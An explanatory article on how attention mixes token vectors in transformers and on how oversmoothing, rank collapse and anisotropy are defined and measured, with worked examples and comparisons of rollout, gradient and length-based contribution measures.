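# Attention mixing, oversmoothing and rank collapse in deep transformer representations

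## Token vectors, layers and why people cluster them

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token. The network is a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. Part of each update is attention, which adds to each vector a weighted average of information from the vectors at other positions. Almost all large language models use this design or a close variant.

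Repeated averaging tends to make vectors more alike. Oversmoothing means that the token vectors of a text grow more similar with depth, and rank collapse means that they all approach one line through the origin. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) compares oversmoothing to mixing dollops of paint on a palette. The colours first form swirls in which each is still visible, and eventually only one colour remains. Lee uses this comparison to explain graph neural networks, where each node repeatedly takes in its neighbours' vectors, and argues that transformers share the problem.

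A common way to interpret a model is to take the vectors from a middle or late layer, cluster them and name each cluster after the tokens in it. These names are reliable only to the extent that a vector still reflects the token at its position, and attention weakens that connection a little at every layer.

### One sentence through one layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Given the sentence "The bank raised rates", with each word as one token, the model first looks up a learned vector of 512 numbers for each token, called its embedding. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so the model adds to each embedding a second vector of the same length, which depends only on the token's position and is built from sines and cosines of different frequencies. BERT, a Google language model used in much of the research on token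 vectors, starts from the sum of three vectors: one for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence (first or second) it belongs to.

As Raschka points out in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, newer models mostly use rotary position embeddings instead of absolute ones, though their overall structure has changed surprisingly little since GPT-2. A rotary scheme leaves the token's embedding unchanged and rotates the vectors that attention compares, so "bank" enters the first layer as the same vector wherever it appears in the text.

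Now stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows for the n tokens and d columns for the d numbers in each vector. Here that makes 4 rows of 512. Attention computes from each row a query and a key, two shorter vectors of length k, and takes the dot product of every query with every key. It divides these scores by √k and applies a softmax to each row, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The result is the attention matrix A, with n rows and n columns. Its row for "bank" might read 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 (invented numbers), one weight for each word of the sentence. With a single attention head, the update in the notation of Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, comes down to

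X′ = X + A X W

where X holds the old vectors and X′ the new ones. The product AX replaces each row by a weighted average of all the rows, so the row for "bank" becomes a tenth of "The", half of "bank", a tenth of "raised" and three tenths of "rates". W is a d-by-d matrix, the product of two learned matrices (the value weights and the output projection). It acts on every row in the same way and determines which features of the average go forward, how strongly and in what direction. A depends on the text and mixes positions; W stays fixed after training and mixes the numbers within a vector. The X at the front is the skip connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged and adds the new material to it.

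The weights in A are averaging weights, but X′ as a whole need not be an average of the old vectors. W can shrink the averaged part, rotate it or reverse its sign. Reversing the sign subtracts what the vectors have in common.

Real layers run several heads in parallel, each with its own A and W, and add up their outputs. Vaswani and colleagues used eight in the original transformer. Attention connects any two positions in one step, but they noted that this leads to "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions", and they used multiple heads to counteract the loss.

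After attention comes a feed-forward layer, two linear maps with a simple non-linearity between them:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, the feed-forward network expands each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, then reduces it back to 512, and has its own skip connection. It applies the same weights to each position separately, so only attention can add information about "rates" to the vector for "bank".

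The next layer starts from the rewritten vectors. The row for "rates" already contains some "bank" and some "raised", so it passes on a mixture. A large attention weight between positions 2 and 4 in the tenth layer therefore links two mixtures, and calling it attention between two words is shorthand. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found this shorthand in many papers.

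### Encoders and decoders

In BERT, every position attends to every other, while in OpenAI's GPT models a position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Devlin et al. (2018) note in *BERT* that the literature often calls the bidirectional version an encoder and the left-context-only version a decoder, because the latter can generate text.

The difference lies in a mask. Before the softmax, a decoder sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and the softmax turns it into a weight of exactly zero. All entries of A above the diagonal vanish. For the example sentence this has consequences that are easy to miss:

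- The row for "The" is 1, 0, 0, 0 in every head and every layer. Nothing from another position ever enters that vector.
- The vector for "bank" comes out the same at every layer whether the text goes on "raised rates" or "collapsed after the flood". A decoder can separate the two senses of the word at that position only if something earlier in the text already separates them.

In a decoder, unlike in an encoder, the possible amount of mixing depends on a token's position, because later tokens can attend to more tokens.

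Training also makes the two kinds differ. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens at random, replace most of them with a mask symbol, and train the final vector at each selected position to predict the original token. A decoder's final vector at "bank" is used to predict the next token, "raised". A decoder's last layers therefore probably hold a good deal of information about a word that has not yet appeared, and information about the current word may not stay prominent.

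### Where the normalisation goes

A transformer layer also contains normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size without mixing positions. Its placement affects how long the vectors get, and some ways of comparing vectors depend on length. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after adding the skip connection. Many later models normalise the input of each sublayer (the attention or feed-forward part) and leave the main path unnormalised. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, named a third arrangement, with normalisation on both sides of the sublayer, and trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters to compare all three.

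| Placement | New vector | Variance of the vectors as depth grows | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the sublayer (Post-LN) | Norm(x + Module(x)) | mostly constant | original transformer, BERT |
| Before the sublayer (Pre-LN) | x + Module(Norm(x)) | exponential growth once training is under way | GPT-3, Llama 3 |
| Before and after (Peri-LN) | x + Norm(Module(Norm(x))) | roughly linear growth | Gemma 2 |

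Under Pre-LN, the variance grows only linearly with depth at the start of training; Kim and colleagues saw the steeper growth appear as training went on. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) treats Post-LN as superseded in modern models and Pre-LN as the prevalent choice. Much of the evidence on token vectors nevertheless comes from BERT, a Post-LN encoder. Most current language models are decoders that place layer normalization differently, so findings about one kind of model may not apply to the other.

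The phrase "the vector after layer 30" has become less clear. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists open-weight models that depart from the plain scheme. Tencent's Hy4 carries four parallel streams past each layer, while older models carry one. GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice, for 106 layer applications from 78 distinct layers. It therefore has two versions of the vector "after layer 30". Anyone who reports on such a model has to state which vector they used.

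### Grouping the vectors

For per-token clustering, a researcher chooses a body of text, a model and a layer. They run the text through the model and store that layer's vector at every position, along with the word and sentence it came from. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) writes this vector as h, with the token as subscript and the layer as superscript. It is a row of X above. An algorithm then groups the stored vectors, and the researcher labels each group based on its words.

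Grouping requires a measure of closeness. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity compares directions only:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Its average over all pairs of token vectors in a text measures how closely the vectors share a direction. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give very different results. The vectors (1, 0) and (30, 0) have cosine similarity 1 but lie 29 apart. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine similarity 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995, while the distance between them stays at √2. If all vectors are first scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(x, y), so both measures rank pairs in the same order of closeness.

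K-means needs the number of groups, K, in advance. It places K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one and moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, then repeats the last two steps until little changes. Density-based methods group vectors in crowded regions separated by emptier space. They determine the number of groups from the data and leave stray vectors out. One line of research calls the groups "latent concepts" and has mostly used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every vector as its own group and repeatedly merges groups. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) did this layer by layer with squared Euclidean distance and K = 1000, a value chosen to avoid both very large groups of more than 1,000 tokens and many small ones with fewer than five word types. People then labelled the groups by hand. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024)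 followed the same procedure and specifies the merging rule, Ward's criterion, which keeps the total variance within groups as small as possible.

Researchers choose many of the clustering settings themselves. For its baseline, *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) dropped words that occur fewer than five times, sampled at most 20 occurrences of each remaining word and used 400 clusters. Without a cap on occurrences, "the" and the comma would presumably dominate the sample. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* replaces the clustering step with a learned codebook, a fixed list of reference vectors, and assigns each token vector to one of them by proximity.

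The way researchers label clusters has also changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, recorded middle-layer vectors from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it solved mathematics problems. They trained a small network to compress these vectors into summaries of the model's state, sorted the summaries into 64 groups with k-means, merged those into 12, and had GPT-5.4 name each from typical stretches of text. When they ran the same pipeline on the raw vectors, the groups mostly reflected individual tokens and vocabulary. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, had found that what the groups reflect also shifts with depth, from word forms towards grammar.

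Interpreting the groups in this way assumes two things. One is that the vectors remain distinct, so that the gaps between groups reflect differences the model preserves. K-means gives no warning when this assumption fails. If it is set to find 400 groups, it will return 400 even when the vectors are identical except for slight scatter.

The other assumption, which matters when researchers label the clusters, is that a vector still represents the token at its position. A cluster containing "bank", "lender" and "creditor" is labelled "financial institutions" based only on the input words. If those vectors had come to hold mainly information about the next word, the label would be wrong even if the cluster were tight. Brunner and colleagues observed that researchers commonly make this assumption without justifying it, for instance when they train classifiers to find a word's properties in its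 vector without checking how much of the word is still there. Clustering is not among their examples, but it depends on the same assumption.

The assumption fails by design for the special classification token that BERT puts in front of every input. Fine-tuning, the further training for a particular task, turns this token's final vector into a summary of the whole text. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* includes these tokens in its clustering as if they were words. A group made up only of classification tokens contains a single word type, so one has to read the sentences to find out what the group has in common.

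### Three separate questions

Doubts about the two assumptions raise three questions, which papers on the subject sometimes conflate. How much of a vector has been mixed in from other positions? Have the vectors of a text become alike in value, direction or the number of dimensions they occupy? Can the input token still be identified from its later vector? Small constructed cases are enough to show that answering one question does not settle the others.

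Suppose that each position in "The bank raised rates" puts practically all its attention on its left neighbour, with "The" attending to "rates", and that there is no skip connection or W. The four vectors then move one place to the right, and the last wraps around to the first position. Mixing is total, because everything in each vector now comes from another position, but the vectors are as different from one another as before. The second position, which held the vector for "bank", now holds the one for "The".

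A feed-forward layer can also make tokens look badly oversmoothed without moving any information between positions. If it adds the same large vector to every position, as in the example with (10, 10), cosine similarity rises close to 1, but subtracting that vector restores every token exactly.

A token's identity can also be lost without any mixing. If a feed-forward layer maps "bank" and "lender" to the same vector, nobody can tell from that vector which word was in the input. Yet the vector contains no information from other positions, and it may lie far from the vectors for "raised" and "rates".

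In trained models, too, a token vector can contain a lot of context and still identify its input token. Brunner and colleagues found that attention in the 12-layer version of BERT mixed context heavily into the token vectors, but they could still recover the input token from most of them.

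## How much of a token vector comes from other positions

Brunner and colleagues found that BERT mixes context heavily, but the amount of mixing depends on how one measures it. Measuring it requires saying what share of a vector each position contributed, and a sum does not always divide into shares. For example, 10, 4 and −8 add up to 6, but there is no good way to say what percentage of the 6 came from the 10. Vectors have the same problem in hundreds of dimensions, and after a feed-forward layer they are not even sums with one term per input token.

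Researchers have therefore estimated contribution from the attention weights, from a vector's sensitivity to small changes in each input, or from the lengths of the vectors that attention adds together. Depending on the measure, estimates of how much of a single attention step's output comes from context range from 19% to 97% for the same BERT model.

### Attention rollout

The simplest method needs only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, read each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Since the weights of a late layer connect vectors that are already mixtures, they trace them back to the input. They multiply the weights along every path through the layers and add up the paths, which amounts to multiplying matrices. To allow for the skip connection they give it half of every update:

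Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â(layer ℓ) · … · Â(layer 2) · Â(layer 1)

Here A is the attention matrix averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of R gives each input token's share of one token vector after layer ℓ. This method is called attention rollout.

Take a text of two tokens that attend equally to themselves and to each other in every layer. Each vector keeps half of itself through the skip connection and gets another quarter of itself back through attention, so its own share after one layer is 0.75. In the second layer it takes three quarters of its own vector and one quarter of the other, which by now contains some of the first token too:

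0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

After a third layer, the token's own share is 0.5625. The excess over one half shrinks by half with each layer, a small example of how repeated averaging converges. With n tokens and uniform attention, a token's own share after ℓ layers is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)/2^ℓ. For 58 tokens and 12 layers, this is 1.7%, almost an equal split.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the model's answer changed. The last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. On a sentiment model, a smaller version of BERT, they used gradients as the benchmark, and rollout's correlation was only slightly higher than raw attention's,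 at 0.13 against 0.09. A rank correlation only checks whether rollout puts the words in the right order, so rollout could score perfectly and still get the size of every share wrong.

The sizes that rollout gives are doubtful. Giving the skip connection half the weight is an assumption. Rollout also omits the matrix W from the attention update, so it counts a vector at full weight even if W shrinks it almost to nothing or reverses its sign. It ignores vector length, so two tokens with equal weights count equally even when one vector is ten times as long as the other, and it leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds further measures on rollout, accordingly uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes and does not claim to track the token vectors themselves.

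In decoders, rollout is also biased towards the opening tokens of any text, whatever the model has learned. With a causal mask, the first token in the two-token example keeps an own share of 1 at every layer. The second token's own share goes 0.75, 0.5625, 0.42 and on towards zero, because none of it enters the first token's vector, so none can return. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this distortion and recommend first correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

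Brunner and colleagues found another difficulty in interpreting attention weights, which is that different weights can produce the same output. Suppose the vector a head passes on for the third token of a text is the average of those for the first two. Then the weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 give the same output as the weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, although the third token's weight has tripled. Each head in BERT works in 64 dimensions, so any text of more than 65 tokens must contain dependencies of this kind, and infinitely many sets of weights generally give the same output. Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that cancels out. This also removes a well-known peak in BERT's middle layers, where heads seem to attend strongly to the separator token that marks the end of a sentence.

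### Sensitivity to the input

Brunner and colleagues measured mixing itself in another way, which they named Hidden Token Attribution. It asks how much a token vector would move if one changed an input vector slightly:

c(i, j) = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

In this formula, xᵢ is the input vector of token i, and hⱼ is the token vector at position j after the layer. For BERT-base, the 12-layer model, the derivative is a 768 by 768 table of numbers. Each number is the rate at which one entry of hⱼ changes with one entry of xᵢ, and the double bars reduce the table to a single number that measures its size. Dividing by the total over all input tokens turns these sizes into shares that sum to 1. Unlike rollout, the derivative takes into account every part of the network, including W, the feed-forward layers and normalisation.

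They applied it to 408 sentences from a paraphrase corpus, between 26 and 92 tokens long and 58 on average.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a token in its own vector | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Tokens that are not the largest contributor to their own vector | 0% | 18% | 30% |

So after a single layer, more than two thirds of the typical vector comes from other tokens, and after the last layer, almost nine tenths does. But an equal split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so the original token contributes about six times an equal share, and for 70% of the vectors no other token contributes more. Brunner and colleagues could also identify the input token in many cases where another token contributed more.

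The context that enters a token's vector is mostly local, and at every depth the immediate neighbours contribute more than any other tokens. Tokens eleven or more places away gain weight in the later layers but do not overtake them. BERT learned this pattern, since attention can reach any position as easily as the next one. These are averages, and individual words vary. In a sentence about a company's long-term growth strategy, the vector for "fit" first draws on its neighbours and then, towards the last layers, on its object, "strategy", and on the same verb in the second sentence of the pair. The vector for "long" draws on "term" and mostly ignores the hyphen in between. The classification token at the front is an exception. It collects most of its context from around the boundary between the two sentences, presumably because BERT was trained in part to decide from this token whether the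 second sentence follows the first.

On a corpus with much shorter sentences, averaging 11 tokens, the own-token shares were only slightly larger. That fits the local pattern, because if distant tokens contribute little, adding more of them lowers the own-token share only slightly.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a gradient, used as a measure of contribution, ignores the size of the input. Suppose a vector is ½a + ½b, where a has length 10 and b has length 1. The derivative with respect to each is ½, so the gradient method gives them equal shares, although a contributes ten times as much to the result. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes. A feed-forward unit below its threshold has a derivative of zero, even if a moderate change to the input would switch it on.

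If the gradient of a token's vector with respect to a word fifty places back is small, the model may never have drawn on that word, or it may have drawn on it and then lost the information among everything else. Lee discusses the same gradient in graph neural networks, where researchers use it to detect over-squashing, the loss of information from distant nodes when too much has to fit into one vector.

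### Lengths of the added pieces

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much each position contributes to a head's output. The output at position i is a sum of pieces, one for each position j. Each piece is the attention weight times the transformed vector xⱼW (plus a constant), and its length serves as the contribution of position j. Large weights often fall on short transformed vectors. For the separator token in BERT, weight and vector length have a rank correlation of −0.69, so the large weights on it multiply short vectors and add little. This agrees with the result of effective attention, which uses a different method. In a German-to-English translation model, others had aligned words by choosing the source word with the largest weight. Choosing the one with the longest piece instead reduced the error against reference word alignments from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best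 layer.

The next step was to bring in the rest of the attention block. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, add the skip connection to the token's own piece and then pass every piece through the normalisation. This split is exact. Normalisation subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation and multiplies by learned scales, and once the standard deviation of the whole sum is known, one can do all of this to each piece separately. The context-mixing ratio is then

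r = ‖context‖ / (‖context‖ + ‖own‖)

where "context" is the sum of all the pieces from other positions and "own" is everything from the token's own vector. They computed it for every token and layer on 992 passages from Wikipedia, for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a model of the same design with a different training recipe. They also computed the ratios that other ways of counting would give.

| What enters the count | Context in BERT-base (mean) | Context in RoBERTa-base (mean) |
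|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the pieces, without skip connection | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, skip connection fixed at half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the actual skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with skip connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The third row is the assumption behind rollout. Measured by length, the skip connection carries far more than half, because the vectors it passes on are much longer than the ones attention produces. This is partly due to the model's weights. By a rough estimate, the value and output matrices shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, but stretch it to 1.86 times its length in BERT-tiny, a miniature version. The mixing ratio is 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large. Attention also gives large weights to short vectors, which shortens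 its output. The learned scales in the normalisation then reduce attention's share a little further.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object that length ignores direction and that a few dimensions with abnormally large values can dominate it. For example, the pieces (10, 0) and (−4, 0) add up to (6, 0). Measured by length, the second contributes two sevenths of the result, although it only cancels part of the first. Their method, ALTI, scores a piece by its closeness to the final sum, measured by the total absolute difference across dimensions. Pieces that lie too far away score zero, as the second piece would here. Deleting the words that ALTI ranked highest changed the predictions of BERT and two related models more than deleting those ranked highest by the gradient methods or rollout.

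None of these splits covers the feed-forward layer, because its non-linearity acts on the whole sum and can't be divided among the pieces. Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), avoids this problem by setting one token's value vector to zero, running the complete layer and measuring how much the output at each other position changes. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) attributes Value Zeroing's better reliability mainly to its coverage of the whole layer.

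### Why the estimates disagree

Set side by side, 18.8% context and 89.3% context look like a contradiction. Much of the gap disappears once one notices that the first figure describes one attention block and the second describes all 12 layers together. If a token kept 81.2% of its vector at each of 12 steps and nothing of it returned through other positions, 8% would remain at the end, close to Brunner's 10.7%. (Ratios of lengths do not strictly multiply like this, so the sum is only a rough guide.)

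The compounding cannot fully explain the disagreement between the two methods, because they already differ after the first layer. The gradient method puts the median token's context share at 69.4% after that layer, while the highest ratio the length-based method finds for any single token in any layer of BERT-base is 61.3%. The texts were different, but that hardly explains why a typical value in one study is above the maximum in the other.

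One likely cause is the order in which the two formulas add contributions and measure their size. Brunner and colleagues measure the size of each token's effect and then add the sizes. Kobayashi and colleagues add the context pieces first and then measure the length of the result. Suppose a token's own piece has length 10, and 57 other tokens each add a piece of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The sizes of the context pieces add up to 57, so the token's own share is 15%. The length of their sum is only √57, about 7.5, which makes the token's own share 57%. With many small contributions in scattered directions, the first formula always gives a higher figure for mixing. Neither formula is wrong. The first is closer to measuring how many other tokens have affected the vector, and the second to measuring how far the context as a whole has moved it.

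Kobayashi and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed when they split the sum, whereas a gradient includes a token's effect on those weights. A token that changes where another token attends therefore counts as a contributor under the gradient method, even if little of its vector reaches that token's position. The gradient also passes through the feed-forward layer, which the vector lengths leave out.

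When the length-based ratios are chained across layers, the result depends heavily on which parts of each layer they include. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) multiplied them in the manner of rollout for a BERT model fine-tuned on movie reviews, and compared the resulting ranking of input words with one based on gradients multiplied by their inputs. Plain rollout had a correlation of −0.24 with the gradient-based ranking. Lengths with the actual skip connection reached 0.73. Adding the normalisation after attention, which gives the version behind the 18.8%, lowered the correlation to −0.21, and also adding the layer's second normalisation raised it to 0.77. A ratio that is exact for one block can therefore be badly misleading when used to calculate contributions across the whole network. Because the benchmark is itself based on gradients, the experiment cannot establish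 whether gradients or lengths measure contribution better.

The two approaches agree much more on comparisons within a model than on absolute amounts. Both find that mixing is strongest in the early layers and depends on the word. In Brunner's results, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep more of their own input through the final layer than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do. In Kobayashi's, frequent words take in more context than rare ones in BERT-base and BERT-large, but not in the smaller versions. In late BERT layers, a cluster of vectors for "the" and "of" should therefore reflect its surroundings more than a cluster for nouns does, whichever percentage is right. Kobayashi and colleagues also found more context in masked tokens, 19% to 30% per block in the middle and deep layers against 15% to 20% overall, as expected where the model has to guess the word.

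### Decoder language models

All these percentages come from encoders and do not carry over directly to decoders. A decoder that normalises before attention has no normalisation after the sum to shrink the context part. The causal mask also makes the possible amount of mixing depend on a token's position, so an average over positions is hard to interpret. Work on decoders from 2025 and 2026 offers less direct evidence.

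*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of the vectors at a given position, or how much information they carry. This entropy rises with depth. As the text gets longer, the entropy levels off later in deep layers than in shallow ones, which suggests that deep layers use a wider window of context. BERT shows a similar pattern, using local context first and distant context later. However, entropy does not show which position the information came from, so it cannot be used to calculate the share that comes from other positions.

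*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to tracing the source. In an 8-layer decoder trained on web text, it measures how strongly the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, depends statistically on earlier vectors. Among the 16 most recent positions, most of that dependence comes through the last position alone. But by the middle layers the last position's vector has already absorbed information from the other fifteen, and the measurement counts all of it under the last position, so the result doesn't show that the others hardly matter.

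*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) tests what happens when mixing between tokens is removed from the upper layers. In the comparison model, newly generated tokens can attend to the prompt only in the lower 24 layers, but can still attend to one another above that. In the diagnostic version, each generated token in the upper layers can attend only to its own position and a fixed marker at the start of the text. The average score over tests of knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics and instruction following fell from 51.2 to 47.2. The upper layers in this model therefore still bring in useful information from other generated tokens, but most of the performance survives without it. The drop measures how useful that information is, not how much of a vector it makes up, since context that makes up 1% of a vector may still decide the next word.

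## Three meanings of collapse and how each is measured

How similar a text's vectors have become is a separate question from how much they have mixed, and papers use "collapse" to mean at least three things. Dovonon and colleagues give three definitions, from strictest to loosest: the vectors become equal, they point in the same direction, or they lie on one line through the origin.

### Equal vectors, equal directions, one line

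Take the matrix X again, with one row for each of the n tokens, and let m be the mean of its rows. Each row is then m plus a deviation. Write M for the matrix whose rows all equal m, and D = X − M for the deviation matrix. Input convergence means that the deviations become negligible next to the mean as depth grows:

‖D‖ / ‖M‖ → 0

The ratio comes from signal processing, where the mean of a signal is its lowest-frequency part and the deviations make up the higher frequencies.

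Angle convergence means that the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens approaches 1:

(2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) → 1, summed over all pairs i < j

Rank collapse requires singular values. The first singular value of X measures how far its rows extend along the direction in which they extend most. The second does the same for the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. If only the first is above zero, all rows lie on one line through the origin and X has rank one. In practice, small scatter keeps the others slightly above zero, so the rank one reports depends on where one sets the threshold. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, needs no threshold. It turns the singular values σ into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

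pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

erank(X) = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

A matrix with five equal singular values and no others has effective rank 5. Effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and rank collapse means that it approaches 1. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) notes that multiplying all the vectors by the same number or reordering the tokens does not change it.

These definitions describe a limit at infinite depth, but a trained model has perhaps 12 or 80 layers, so researchers have to judge how small a ratio counts as collapse. With 58 tokens and a ratio of 0.1, one vector can still differ from the mean by about three quarters of the mean's length.

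Each definition implies the next. If the deviations become negligible, every vector is nearly equal to m, so they all point the same way. If they all point the same way, each is a positive multiple of one shared direction, so they lie on one line. Neither implication holds in reverse, as a few small sets of vectors show.

| Vectors | Ratio ‖D‖ / ‖M‖ | Mean cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
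| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0) | infinite, since the mean is zero | −1 | 1 |
| (10, 1), (10, 0), (10, −1) | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.31 |

The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) share a direction but differ in length, so they show angle convergence without input convergence. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on one line but point in opposite directions, so they have rank one without angle convergence. Dovonon and colleagues found a similar case in a simplified transformer, where every token vector turns into a multiple of the same fixed vector, but the multiple differs from token to token.

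Papers do not use these names consistently. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) points out that Dong and colleagues, who first studied rank collapse in transformers in 2021, measured the distance from X to the nearest matrix with identical rows. This is a test of input convergence. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) tracks "rank collapse" with an average cosine, which tests for angle convergence, and reports that other metrics behave similarly in practice. That may well hold for the models in the paper, but for the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) the metric gives −1, the furthest possible value from collapse, although the matrix with these rows has rank one.

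Even those who do measure dimensions count them in different ways. Take a matrix with singular values 3 and 1:

- The effective rank as defined above is 1.75.
- *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses the same name and formula but starts from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which behave like squared singular values. With 9 and 1 in place of 3 and 1, the result is 1.38.
- The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ² with λ = σ², is 1.22.
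- The stable rank, Σσ² / σ₁², is 1.11.

All four equal 1 for a matrix of rank one and k for a matrix with k equal singular values and the rest zero. For other matrices, they differ in how much weight they give to small singular values. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that effective rank responds more than the participation ratio to a long tail of small values. Two papers can therefore report quite different numbers of dimensions for the same model, even when the vectors are the same.

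### A large shared component

The vectors (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1) have cosines of 0.98 or more, and their ratio is only 0.08, so by both measures they have nearly collapsed. Centring them, by subtracting their mean (10, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), three evenly spaced points that are easy to separate. Centring also lowers their effective rank from 1.31 to 1, because the three points lie on a line. A low effective rank therefore does not mean that vectors are hard to tell apart either.

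Trained models have a shared component of this kind. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different contexts in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 through much of the network and close to 1 in the last layer. This high similarity between unrelated tokens is called anisotropy.

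Anisotropy differs from oversmoothing, which concerns the tokens of one input. When a model processes two texts separately, attention cannot average their vectors together, so any similarity between them has another cause. That cause also raises the similarity within each text. If tokens from unrelated sentences have an average cosine of 0.99, an average of 0.95 within one sentence is not evidence of severe oversmoothing.

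Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine between random words at the same layer from the similarity within a sentence. After this correction, words in the same GPT-2 sentence were no more similar than random words in most layers. In BERT, the excess was above 0.20 in nearly every layer. But part of this excess comes from the formula. Ethayarajh measures similarity within a sentence by comparing each word with the sentence's mean vector, while the baseline compares individual words with each other. A mean vector is closer to its members than they are to one another. For 12 vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.4, the cosine with their mean is 0.67, so the formula gives an excess of 0.27 even if random words also have an average cosine of 0.4. Using pairwise cosines for both measurements avoids this problem.

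The baseline can also hide a real collapse. If the vectors from all texts converged to a single vector, both averages would reach 1 and their difference would be zero. A difference of zero can therefore mean either that the texts show no oversmoothing of their own or that all their vectors have collapsed together. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the averages themselves.

### A few dominant dimensions

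Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, so we can calculate how much each dimension contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In the most anisotropic layer of BERT, one dimension out of 768 accounted for 88% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, another model of similar size, one dimension accounted for 99% or more. In GPT-2's last layer, the top three dimensions together accounted for 97%.

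In XLNet's final layer, the dominant dimension has an average value of 180, while the other dimensions average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. A value of 180 adds 32,400 to a vector's squared length, while the other 767 dimensions together add only about 460. If the dominant dimension had the same value in every vector, two vectors with nothing else in common would still have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

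A constant value of this kind raises every cosine by about the same amount and leaves the ranking of pairs intact. But the dominant dimensions also vary between tokens, which is a bigger problem for comparing them. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the one dominant dimension from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so which tokens counted as similar had almost completely changed. Despite their large effect on cosines, setting the dominant dimensions to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet barely affected the model's predictions. This mismatch was smaller in BERT. The values in these dimensions often depended on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the input, so a similarity score could reflect punctuation more than meaning.

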